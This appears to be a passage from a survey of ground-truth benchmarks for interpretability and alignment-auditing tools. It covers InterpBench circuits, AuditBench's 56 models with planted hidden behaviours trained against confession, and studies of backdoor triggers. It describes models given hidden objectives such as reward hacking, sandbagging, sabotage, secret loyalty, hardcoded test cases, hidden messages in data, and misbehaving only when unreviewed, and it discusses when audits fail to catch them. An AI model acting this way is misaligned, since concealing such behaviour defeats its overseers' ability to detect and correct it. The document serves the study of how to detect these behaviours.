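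In the second comparison, which was more relevant to testing tools, the researchers ran ACDC at many thresholds on all three kinds of model. They replaced the output of each component that ACDC rejected with that component's average output, then measured the remaining accuracy. Across thresholds, the accuracy of the InterpBench models correlated with that of the natural models at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models. ACDC also tended to recover circuits more easily from the Tracr models. When tested with ACDC, the InterpBench models therefore seem much more like natural models than the Tracr models do, but the natural models are tiny networks that each do a single task, so the comparison establishes nothing about language models.

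Further tests by Gupta and colleagues raised doubts about the circuits themselves. They repeated their single-component tests with kinds of ablation not used in training. Replacing components with their average output gave the same reassuring results as swapping, but when components were replaced with zeros, at least one component outside the circuit affected the output in eight of the 16 models. The worst result came from a model that compares the frequencies of opening and closing brackets, where half of the outside components each changed at least 75 percent of the answers. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit's own components changed nothing, while zeroing one outside the circuit changed 10 percent of the answers.

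Components outside the circuit are allowed to output constants, which may explain much of the effect of zeroing them. If a component always adds 2, zeroing it changes the answer even though it carries no information about the input. Most of the outside components with large effects varied very little across inputs. But Gupta and colleagues could not account for all of them, and they accept that the circuits may not be "entirely true".

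The results were harder to explain away when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their averages at once. Two models still gave only correct answers, but the `frac_prevs` model gave none within the permitted error of 0.05. About 16 percent of its answers were off by more than 0.25, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that so many simultaneous changes can put any model into an abnormal state. The outside components may also have been backing each other up, since the training used for these 16 models swapped only one component at a time. The label "outside the circuit" is therefore well supported for single swaps but less certain for other interventions.

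### Five tools on 16 models

Gupta and colleagues then scored five tools by the area under the ROC curve. Three were ACDC, subnetwork probing, and a version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask over edges instead of nodes. The other two use gradients to estimate the effect of every swap at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change a swap would make to an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the original input and the corrupted one.

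The next table compares ACDC with each of the other tools. The effect size is the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other tool's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | *p*-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
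| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat the node version of subnetwork probing, although Conmy and colleagues had not been able to separate the two methods in earlier tests. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. The node version can't reject an edge between two nodes that it keeps, so it loses points whenever the true circuit uses both nodes but not the edge between them. The edge version can reject such edges, and it nearly matched ACDC, judging by effect size.

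Gupta and colleagues describe EAP with integrated gradients as matching ACDC on these tasks because the difference between them is not statistically significant, but a test on only 16 models could easily miss a real difference. The effect sizes don't support a firm order among the top three tools either. ACDC "significantly" beat the edge version of subnetwork probing, yet that tool's effect size put it slightly closer to ACDC than EAP with integrated gradients was. A safer reading is that these three tools did about equally well, the node version of subnetwork probing did worse, and plain EAP did much worse.

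Even this ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. When they inspected the models by hand, they found unusually small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until every check succeeded. They suggest the small gradients could explain the poor results of subnetwork probing and plain EAP, which both depend on gradients.

The results are consistent with the explanation that a thoroughly trained model can behave like a switch, whose output hardly responds to small changes but flips after a large one. Plain EAP measures only the response to small changes around one input, so it would give an important edge a score near zero. Averaging gradients along the way to the other input would probably capture the flip, and ACDC makes the full swap. ACDC may also have had an advantage because its swaps are the same kind of intervention that the training used to build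 in the circuit.

Small gradients may not be the only cause, though, because earlier research had already found problems with plain EAP in other models. Ranking the same tools on models whose training stopped earlier would help separate the two explanations.

Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a worst-case test. They argue that a tool that can't find circuits in such small models won't give faithful results on large ones. The small gradients weaken this argument, because a tool could fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply to a language model.

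### Later tests on the same models

Several research groups used InterpBench again in 2026. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares a new method, CircuitLasso, with both versions of EAP on 16 InterpBench models. It counts missed and superfluous edges separately, a distinction that the area under a curve does not show. Between 72 and 81 percent of each tool's errors were true edges that it had missed. EAP with integrated gradients missed 1.65 edges per model on average, and CircuitLasso missed 1.90. Someone who uses such a circuit to explain a model therefore has more reason to worry about missing parts than superfluous ones, at least on models like these.

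Known circuits can also serve as training data. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. Its median area on 16 unseen models was 0.946. This fell only to 0.926 when they turned off the information passing, so most of its success came from assessing edges individually. Training on known circuits brought no clear advantage over an existing method that they adapted, which uses no correct circuits and is fitted to each model separately. That method's median was 0.950.

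To get enough training data, Tan and colleagues tried to make 30 more models from TracrBench programs, but only eight passed their quality check. If failures were as common when Gupta and colleagues made the original collection, InterpBench may over-represent programs that a transformer can easily be trained to implement.

After a circuit is found, someone still has to work out what each part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language models can do this. They traced each of the 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits back to its line in the RASP program and assigned it one of five roles. In `frac_prevs`, for example, the first MLP layer is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator". The language model receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. It proposes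 what each component does, writes code to test the idea with ablations and swaps, and revises the idea if the test fails.

| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers", and a model that always answered "mapper" would score 44 percent. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models earned less than 60 percent of the available marks on them. The stronger models usually started from a sensible hypothesis but planned an incomplete test or wrote code that failed. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code ended in an error.

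Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task because a language model may remember the published answer. Obscure compiled programs are less prone to this problem than famous circuits, an advantage that will matter more as language models do more interpretability work. By their figures, InterpBench's circuits are small, averaging 1.94 components.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used Gupta and colleagues' training method to test a different kind of tool, which judges whether two networks work the same way without explaining either. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They trained 100 varied transformers to follow each program. All 600 do the task with at least 96 percent accuracy,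 so it is hard to tell from their answers which method they use.

Sun and Toneva's measure runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how easily one network's internal activations can be converted into another's. It was high for networks that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 across all pairs of sorting networks, including pairs that followed the same program, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. Ordinary training could not have provided this test, because nobody would have known which of the 600 networks sorted and which counted.

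### Features and natural language models

Researchers have so far made little use of these benchmarks to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Known circuits should in principle suit such a test, since the tool ought to recover the program's variables. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out because each of their models performs only one task and has too few features to need superposition, the problem these tools are meant to solve. They suggest training models that contain many circuits, and controlling which directions in the activations hold each variable as well as which head computes it.

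Benchmarks on larger models usually lack a known circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, consider InterpBench's tasks relatively simple and compare tools across a wider range of tasks and models. They score circuits found in one InterpBench model against its known circuit, using the area under the ROC curve. For the ordinary language models, they score a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well the model still performs the task when only the circuit is left intact, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Gradient-based attribution methods and methods that learn a mask did best. This slightly strengthens the suspicion that InterpBench's small gradients put such methods at a disadvantage, although the two benchmarks measure success differently. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in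 a competition that used the same scoring.

Faithfulness can be measured on any model, but it is not the same as finding the right circuit. When Gupta and colleagues left only the intended circuit of InterpBench's `frac_prevs` model intact, the model gave no acceptable answers. A tool that returned exactly that circuit would match the answer key but fail a test of faithfulness.

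## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

The mechanisms of compiled transformers are known, but each model does only one small task. To test tools on large language models, researchers have gone back to using a known behaviour as the ground truth. They fine-tune a model (train an existing model a little further) until it behaves in a certain way, then ask an examiner to discover what they taught it. They now plant a disposition, such as agreeing with users even when they are wrong or giving only praise to people from one company.

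Unlike an image classifier, a language model can answer questions about itself, and it would make a poor test if it revealed the hidden behaviour when first asked. The experimenters therefore also train the model not to reveal it. The examiner has to describe the behaviour in words, much as in the auditing game that Hubinger proposed in 2021.

### Blind exercises with people

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked human teams to find a language model's hidden objective. The objective was based on reward hacking, which means doing whatever earns a high score in training, whether or not people want it. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to a summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

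Later exercises with other kinds of model had very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities during tests classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once it was allowed to train them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. But those saboteurs were much easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

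Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and experts are scarce. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that could replace human auditors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can start the agent afresh as often as it likes and measure how much each tool helps.

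On the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise, a single agent found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data were key to success. This is evidence for white-box tools, which inspect a model's internals, over black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs. But the evidence comes from a single model, which Anthropic had also used to develop the agent.

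### Fifty-six models and 14 behaviours

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains many more models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available language model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Always flatters the user |
| Emotional bond | Tries to make the user attached to it |
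| Self-promotion | Subtly promotes itself |
| Increasing pep | Gets much more cheerful as a conversation goes on |
| Defer to users | Agrees with users even when they are wrong |
| Defend objects | Gets defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects |
| Animal welfare | Withholds information if the user might harm animals |
| Contextual optimism | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback |
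| Secret loyalty | Slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions |
| Anti-AI regulation | Is sceptical of specific laws on AI |
| Hallucinated citations | Invents sources on AI safety |
| Hardcoded test cases | Presents code that only passes the tests as a full solution |
| Reward wireheading | Writes reward functions that an AI system could exploit |
| Data poisoning | Hides messages about AI welfare in text it believes is synthetic data |

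The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. The other was to train it on 40,000 synthetic documents about invented tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These documents describe the behaviour without giving examples of it, but a model trained on them still starts to behave that way when told that it is PRISM-4.

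The researchers then trained the models against confessing, in a milder and a stronger version. The 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two strengths produced 56 models. In a post from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues say that before this step, models that had learned from demonstrations confessed in response to about 9 percent of test prompts, and those that had learned from documents did so for 51 percent. After the stronger version, the rates were about 1 and 2 percent.

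The first batch of models also had an unintended fault. After answering, a model sometimes went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost always from models with the stronger training. They traced it to an error in the training data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. An examiner who had reported the fault would have been right but received no credit, because behavioural ground truth covers only what the experimenters planted on purpose, and a model may have other faults.

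### The examiner and the score

The examiner is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model under study in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also has another tool. After generating 25,000 tokens of its own, it must narrow its findings to ten guesses. Another language model then judges whether any guess describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set-up, and the success rate is the share of runs with a correct guess.

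This differs in several ways from the 1,000-person trial of feature-synthesis tools.

| | Image-classifier trial | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Planted item | A trigger that causes one wrong label | A disposition that can show itself in many ways |
| Examiner | Online workers, 100 per survey | An AI agent, 16 runs per model |
| Evidence | Ten finished images | Whatever the agent chooses to ask for |
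| Answer | One of eight options | Ten guesses in the agent's own words |
| Marking | Right or wrong option | A language model's judgement |
| Score from guessing | 12.5% | Not known |

Free-form answers are generally harder because the agent has to come up with the behaviour on its own. But wrong guesses aren't penalised, so an agent that always listed common faults such as flattery and excessive agreement would sometimes be right without investigating. A 49 percent success rate in one test therefore isn't comparable to 49 percent in the other.

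Answers about dispositions are also harder to grade than answers about triggers, because they can be partly right, while a trigger such as a fork is either identified or not. Agents studying the increasingly peppy model sometimes had summaries that described its growing enthusiasm, but they interpreted this as sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

An AI examiner makes it easy to repeat the test. Each set-up's score is based on 896 runs, so if the runs were independent, its standard error would be at most √(0.25/896), or about 1.7 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because runs on the same model are likely to succeed or fail together. The results also may not apply to human examiners. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggled in ways a human wouldn't, for example by losing track during a long investigation.

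### Black-box tools and white-box tools

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. Each of these tools also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent gets all the results at once. A fourth black-box tool, Petri, gives the agent summaries and transcripts of conversations that another auditing agent has already held with the model.

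| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Of the five white-box set-ups, one used sparse autoencoders. Another used the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict if they came from the last layer. A third used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The other two used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. One direction was meant to make the model more honest, and the other to make it answer as it does when prefilling gets it to confess.

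These tools helped on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, raising the agent's success rate from 40.2 percent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 percent across the five white-box set-ups. On models trained on demonstrations with the same milder training, the success rate was about 34 percent with or without them. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for demonstrations.

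Some effects on individual models were much larger than the averages. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders showed it features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

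No white-box tool helped with contextual optimism, the behaviour that depends on the user being an Anthropic researcher. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 on another. When the models generated messages in the user's role, those messages often described the user as working at Anthropic, so the agent compared the models' responses to users from different companies.

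A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent investigated instead of the hidden behaviour. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

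The table compares the tools unevenly, so it doesn't show that looking inside a model is less useful than talking to it. The plain black-box tools did no better than chat, so the benefit came from the second model, which collected many varied outputs and could take hints from the agent. The sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles had no such help. They always returned results from the same 50 generic prompts, where a disposition that appears only in special situations may leave little sign. A fairer comparison would let the agent choose the prompts for the white-box tools too.

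The researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the milder training against confession. This may also partly explain why white-box tools did worse on the other models.

### The same behaviour, planted differently

Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, so AuditBench can show how much the method of planting a behaviour affects the result. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. It succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time on models with the same 14 behaviours that were trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training.

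The difference is even larger for scaffolded text completion, the best tool. On models trained on documents, it succeeded 86.6 percent of the time with the milder training and 82.6 percent with the stronger. The four groups are equal in size and the overall average is 58.0 percent, so the average for the two groups trained on demonstrations must be

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4 percent.

The text-completion tool would have scored about 85 percent on a benchmark made only from the document models, and about 31 percent on one made only from the demonstration models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the document models' training format. These models learned by predicting ordinary text, and the tool has them continue such text. It may therefore be recovering material from the training documents, which would not exist if the disposition had arisen another way. Narrow fine-tuning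 is also known to leave readable traces in a model's activations.

The planting method also affects which tools look useful. Someone who tested only on the document models would confidently recommend scaffolded text completion. But on the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points, which gives little reason to use any of them.

A score on AuditBench therefore depends on the behaviour, the planting method and the training against confession, as well as on the tool. Similarly, the overall average in the image-classifier trial depended heavily on how many of the trojans were style trojans. Nobody knows which planting method best resembles the way a real model acquires an unwanted disposition. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways.

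### Training the model to describe itself

An introspection adapter, a newer method, is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. Researchers train the adapter on many models whose behaviours they know, then add it to a model they want to examine. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that this method identified AuditBench's hidden behaviours better than all the black-box and white-box methods, including the scaffolded tools, in a comparison that used AuditBench's own agent. The finding that black-box tools do best therefore applies only to the 13 set-ups of the original study.

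An adapter's performance depends on the models it is trained on. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that a basic version quickly memorised its training models, after which its results on AuditBench got slightly worse. They created extra training models by averaging the weights of existing ones, which blends their behaviours. This raised the share of AuditBench behaviours that the models could describe by 4.7 percentage points. Each adapter works only on models fine-tuned from the same original model, so an auditor would need access to that original and a set of models fine-tuned from it.

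### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test a model for a suspected behaviour by training it a little further on that behaviour. A model that already shows the behaviour, even if only in rare situations, should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. This difference disappears if the training is too powerful, because then any model can learn the behaviour. They therefore update only a randomly chosen share *p* of the trainable weights.

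A language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears after this training. To allow for behaviours that are hard to learn in general, Kane and colleagues divide by the score after training all the weights:

*R* = (score after training a share *p*) / (score after training all).

If a model scores 40 after training 5 percent of its weights and 80 after training all of them, *R* is 0.5. The auditor then compares this value with *R* for a different model or behaviour.

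Kane and colleagues first made five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that behaved well regardless of its instructions. Ten ways of prompting the models to reveal the behaviour, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish these models from their controls. Limited fine-tuning distinguished all five pairs, and for most behaviours the gap between model and control was widest when the fine-tuning changed 3 to 10 percent of the weights.

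They also trained each of the five models on examples of all five behaviours, to see whether the method could identify the right one without a control model. With 5 percent of the weights, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own behaviour but not the others. The exception was a model that left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five learned well.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were made from. These seven were trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession, a combination that was the hardest for AuditBench's agent. The training examples were related to the planted behaviour but did not show it directly. For the model that opposed AI regulation, the examples were of dismissing internal safety checks and arguing for releasing powerful models quickly.

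This result is less impressive than it first appears, because Kane and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for and chose models that showed it clearly before the test. The comparison model also lacked all of the AuditBench models' extra training, so some of the difference might come from that training in general. In the first experiment, controls had largely ruled out this possibility.

The tests also covered three behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the weights trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, which matches the search.

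Gemma3-27b-it, another open-weight model, tends to express distress in long conversations. It needed fewer weights to recover this behaviour than two comparison models did, and fewer than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or to keep mentioning birds. But the required share was 15 to 25 percent in the comparison between models and 5 percent in the comparison between behaviours, so an auditor would have to try several values of *p* without knowing in advance which to trust.

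Kane and colleagues have not compared limited fine-tuning with other auditing methods in a realistic setting, and they have not measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. Auditors also can't use it to start an investigation, because they must already have a suspicion and examples that match it. AuditBench's agent has to come up with the suspicion itself. Limited fine-tuning might be useful for checking the agent's ten guesses, but even when it confirms one, it doesn't show which situations bring out the behaviour.

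## Whether planted behaviours are easier to find than learned ones

Kane and colleagues tried their method on a few behaviours that nobody had planted, but most tests with known answers use only planted ones. An auditor of a real model will mostly look for faults that arose by accident during ordinary training. If those are harder to find than planted ones, the tests overstate how well the tools work. Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting one tends to create a strong association between the trigger and the wrong label.

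### How strong a planted trigger is

They take this point from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), although that paper's main argument is that nothing in principle separates a trigger from an ordinary feature. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the labels, which were still correct. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Some triggers don't require any change to the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers make a network more likely to predict "deer". Anyone who wants to detect planted triggers therefore has to assume something about how they differ from features like these.

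Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they define strength by how much one more training example matters. Let *g*(*k*) be the network's average margin on images that contain a feature, when its training set included exactly *k* other images with that feature. The margin measures how clearly the network prefers an image's given label to the alternatives. The feature's strength is then

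*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more training photograph of it noticeably improves a network's results on that breed, whereas one more photograph with some sky in it changes very little.

A trojan that works has to be fairly strong by this definition. The network should rarely give the planted label without any poisoned images, so *g*(0) is low, and it gives that label often with all *p* of them, so *g*(*p*) is high. The average strength between these two points is (*g*(*p*) − *g*(0))/*p*, so the strength must be at least that high somewhere between them. This doesn't show that the trigger is stronger than every natural feature that occurs equally often, which is what the assumption says.

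To check the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned between 1.5 and 10 percent of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of eight versions of the attack, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random subset of usually half the images. They then estimated how much including poisoned images in the training set raised the margin on each image. In seven of the eight cases, this estimate separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.97.

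In the remaining case the area was only 0.61, although the trojan worked very well. A random half of that dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers used subsets of 30 percent, the area rose to 0.99. The measured strength is therefore not the same as how firmly a trained network holds an association.

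A better test of the assumption is to search the training data without knowing which images are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues looked for groups of training images that most strongly reinforce one another, removed the 10 percent of images that appeared most often in these groups (20 percent in one case), and trained a new network. Its accuracy on images with the trigger was 83 to 85 percent in all eight cases, compared with 11 to 76 percent before the removal. The search mostly found the trojan, though it could have found a natural feature instead.

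These results only indirectly support the warning about the 12 trojans in the image-classifier benchmark. Each of those trojans affected a far smaller share of the training images than the ones in CIFAR-10 did, and the natural-feature ones worked less than half the time. A feature can also strongly affect training without being easy for a tool to draw or a person to recognise. The network learned the style trojans almost as reliably as the patches, but no tool could reveal them. Still, if triggers and natural features differ only in degree, experimenters can choose how strong to make a trigger, and a test with weak triggers may be a fair substitute for a search for natural faults.

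### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The evidence for language models is more direct. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which made them misbehave more generally. Another six had learned a guessing game in which they hint at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

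For each model, the researchers did the following.

1. Run the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, for the first five tokens of each text.
3. Average the differences over all the texts. This gives one direction for each of the five positions.
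4. Translate each direction into the words it most resembles, using a tool called Patchscope.
5. Add a multiple of the direction to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

Between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words for the average difference on random web text were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than how the cake model handles cakes. Adding the direction also produced text much like the training data. When the researchers asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write a cake recipe.

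They then gave this evidence to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details. Agents without the evidence could still question both the fine-tuned model and the original.

| Evidence from activation differences | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
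|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had the evidence but asked no questions therefore did far better than one that asked 50 questions without the evidence. The guessing-game models were an exception, because their answers openly revealed what they had been trained to do.

For auditing, the most important comparison is with broader training. Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis on three chat models, using each model's version from before chat training as the original. They found little or no sign of the training in the activation differences, but they could have missed something because they didn't have the companies' training data and used a public collection of chats instead. Models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images fell in between, with a faint trace that sometimes let the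 agent identify the subject.

When the researchers compared ten of the false-fact models with versions that had received neither chat training nor narrow training, the agent identified the planted facts about as well as before. An auditor could therefore use the method without the exact model that the experimenters started from. But the experiment also suggests that the planted signal is artificially strong, since chat training, which is much larger and more varied, did not hide it.

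The likely cause is overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so a constant bias towards cakes helps the model predict the data slightly better. To test this, Minder and colleagues took three fine-tuned models and reset their activations to the original values, but only along the direction the researchers had found. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the direction represents a bias that helps only on the fine-tuning data. The third got slightly worse at predicting web text, but it was also sensitive to changes in unrelated directions.

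### Making the traces fainter

One remedy is to make the training data less uniform. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting they tested.

Mixing in ordinary texts also made the models learn the false facts less firmly, though the effect was modest in two of the three models tested. In Llama 3.2 1B, only 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the traces to the baseline level, but the false facts were weakened more than in the other two. Training on fewer documents had a similar drawback. The researchers also tried to stop the models from using the telltale directions during fine-tuning, but substantial traces remained, and the agent did worse on only one of three models.

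For the models trained on bad advice, adding ordinary chats to the training data reduced the traces without removing them, and the agent with activation differences still did better than the best agent without them. Most of the misbehaviour remained, which suggests that people who build test models can make a behaviour harder to detect without losing it.

These experiments may also help explain why AuditBench's agent did much better on models trained on synthetic documents than on those trained on demonstrations, since half of the demonstration data was ordinary conversations. The two groups also differed in other ways, so mixing in ordinary data is only one possible reason.

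Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. These traces directly help a method that compares the activations with those of the original model, but they may not help one that only prompts the model and reads its answers. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore change how tools rank as well as raise their scores.

### A tool tried on faults nobody planted

Casper and colleagues' SNAFUE method searches for natural images that fool a classifier when pasted onto a photograph. They also ran it on ResNet-18, a smaller ImageNet classifier in which they had planted nothing. Three earlier papers had each reported three successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers. Researchers had designed all nine by hand, interpreting the network and then trying out images.

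Without human help, SNAFUE found natural images that worked as attacks for all nine pairs of classes. In most cases the images had features similar to those the earlier researchers had identified, and some had features nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the tool can find real weaknesses. But Casper and colleagues already knew that an attack existed for each pair, which an auditor would not know.

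They then tried pairs for which no attack was known. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they chose the five classes that the network most often confused with it. For a harder test, they tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and traffic lights. They chose these because a vehicle that fails to recognise a pedestrian is a realistic danger. SNAFUE supplied ten natural patches for each pair.

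| | Easily confused classes | Clothing and traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked at least half the time | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that fooled the network on at least one image | 4,999 | 87 |

When the two classes were similar, SNAFUE found many faults that people could describe in words. Pictures of cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and pictures of young children made it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. But the success rate of 6.9 percent is not impressive in itself, since patches cut from the middle of pictures of the target class worked 10.4 percent of the time after the same amount of screening. This comparison slightly favours the cut patches, because SNAFUE has to leave out images that the network already associates with the target class, but it shows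 how easily a network confuses similar classes.

Between clothing and traffic objects, only one natural patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time. Synthetic patches usually did, so patches can push the network from one class to the other. Casper and colleagues leave open whether SNAFUE missed natural images that would have worked or whether hardly any exist. Nobody planted these faults, so there is no list of correct answers to settle the question.

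The planted trojans also linked unrelated things, such as forks and cicadas, yet SNAFUE's pictures helped most people choose the right natural-feature trigger. The contrast fits the idea that planted links are easier to find, but the same contrast would appear if the ordinary network had no strong link between jerseys and fire engines. The trojan result also measures how often people recognised a trigger, while the other measures how often a patch fooled a network.

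SNAFUE's success with the nine known attacks shows that a tool that does well on trojans can also work on natural faults, but not that the trojan benchmark predicts which tools will work on natural faults. Testing that would require running several tools on both kinds of fault and comparing the rankings.

### Inputs that work but were not planted

Planted behaviours may be too easy to find, but the triggers planted for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, were hard to recover. Entrants easily found inputs that set off the planted outputs, but these were rarely the ones the organisers had planted.

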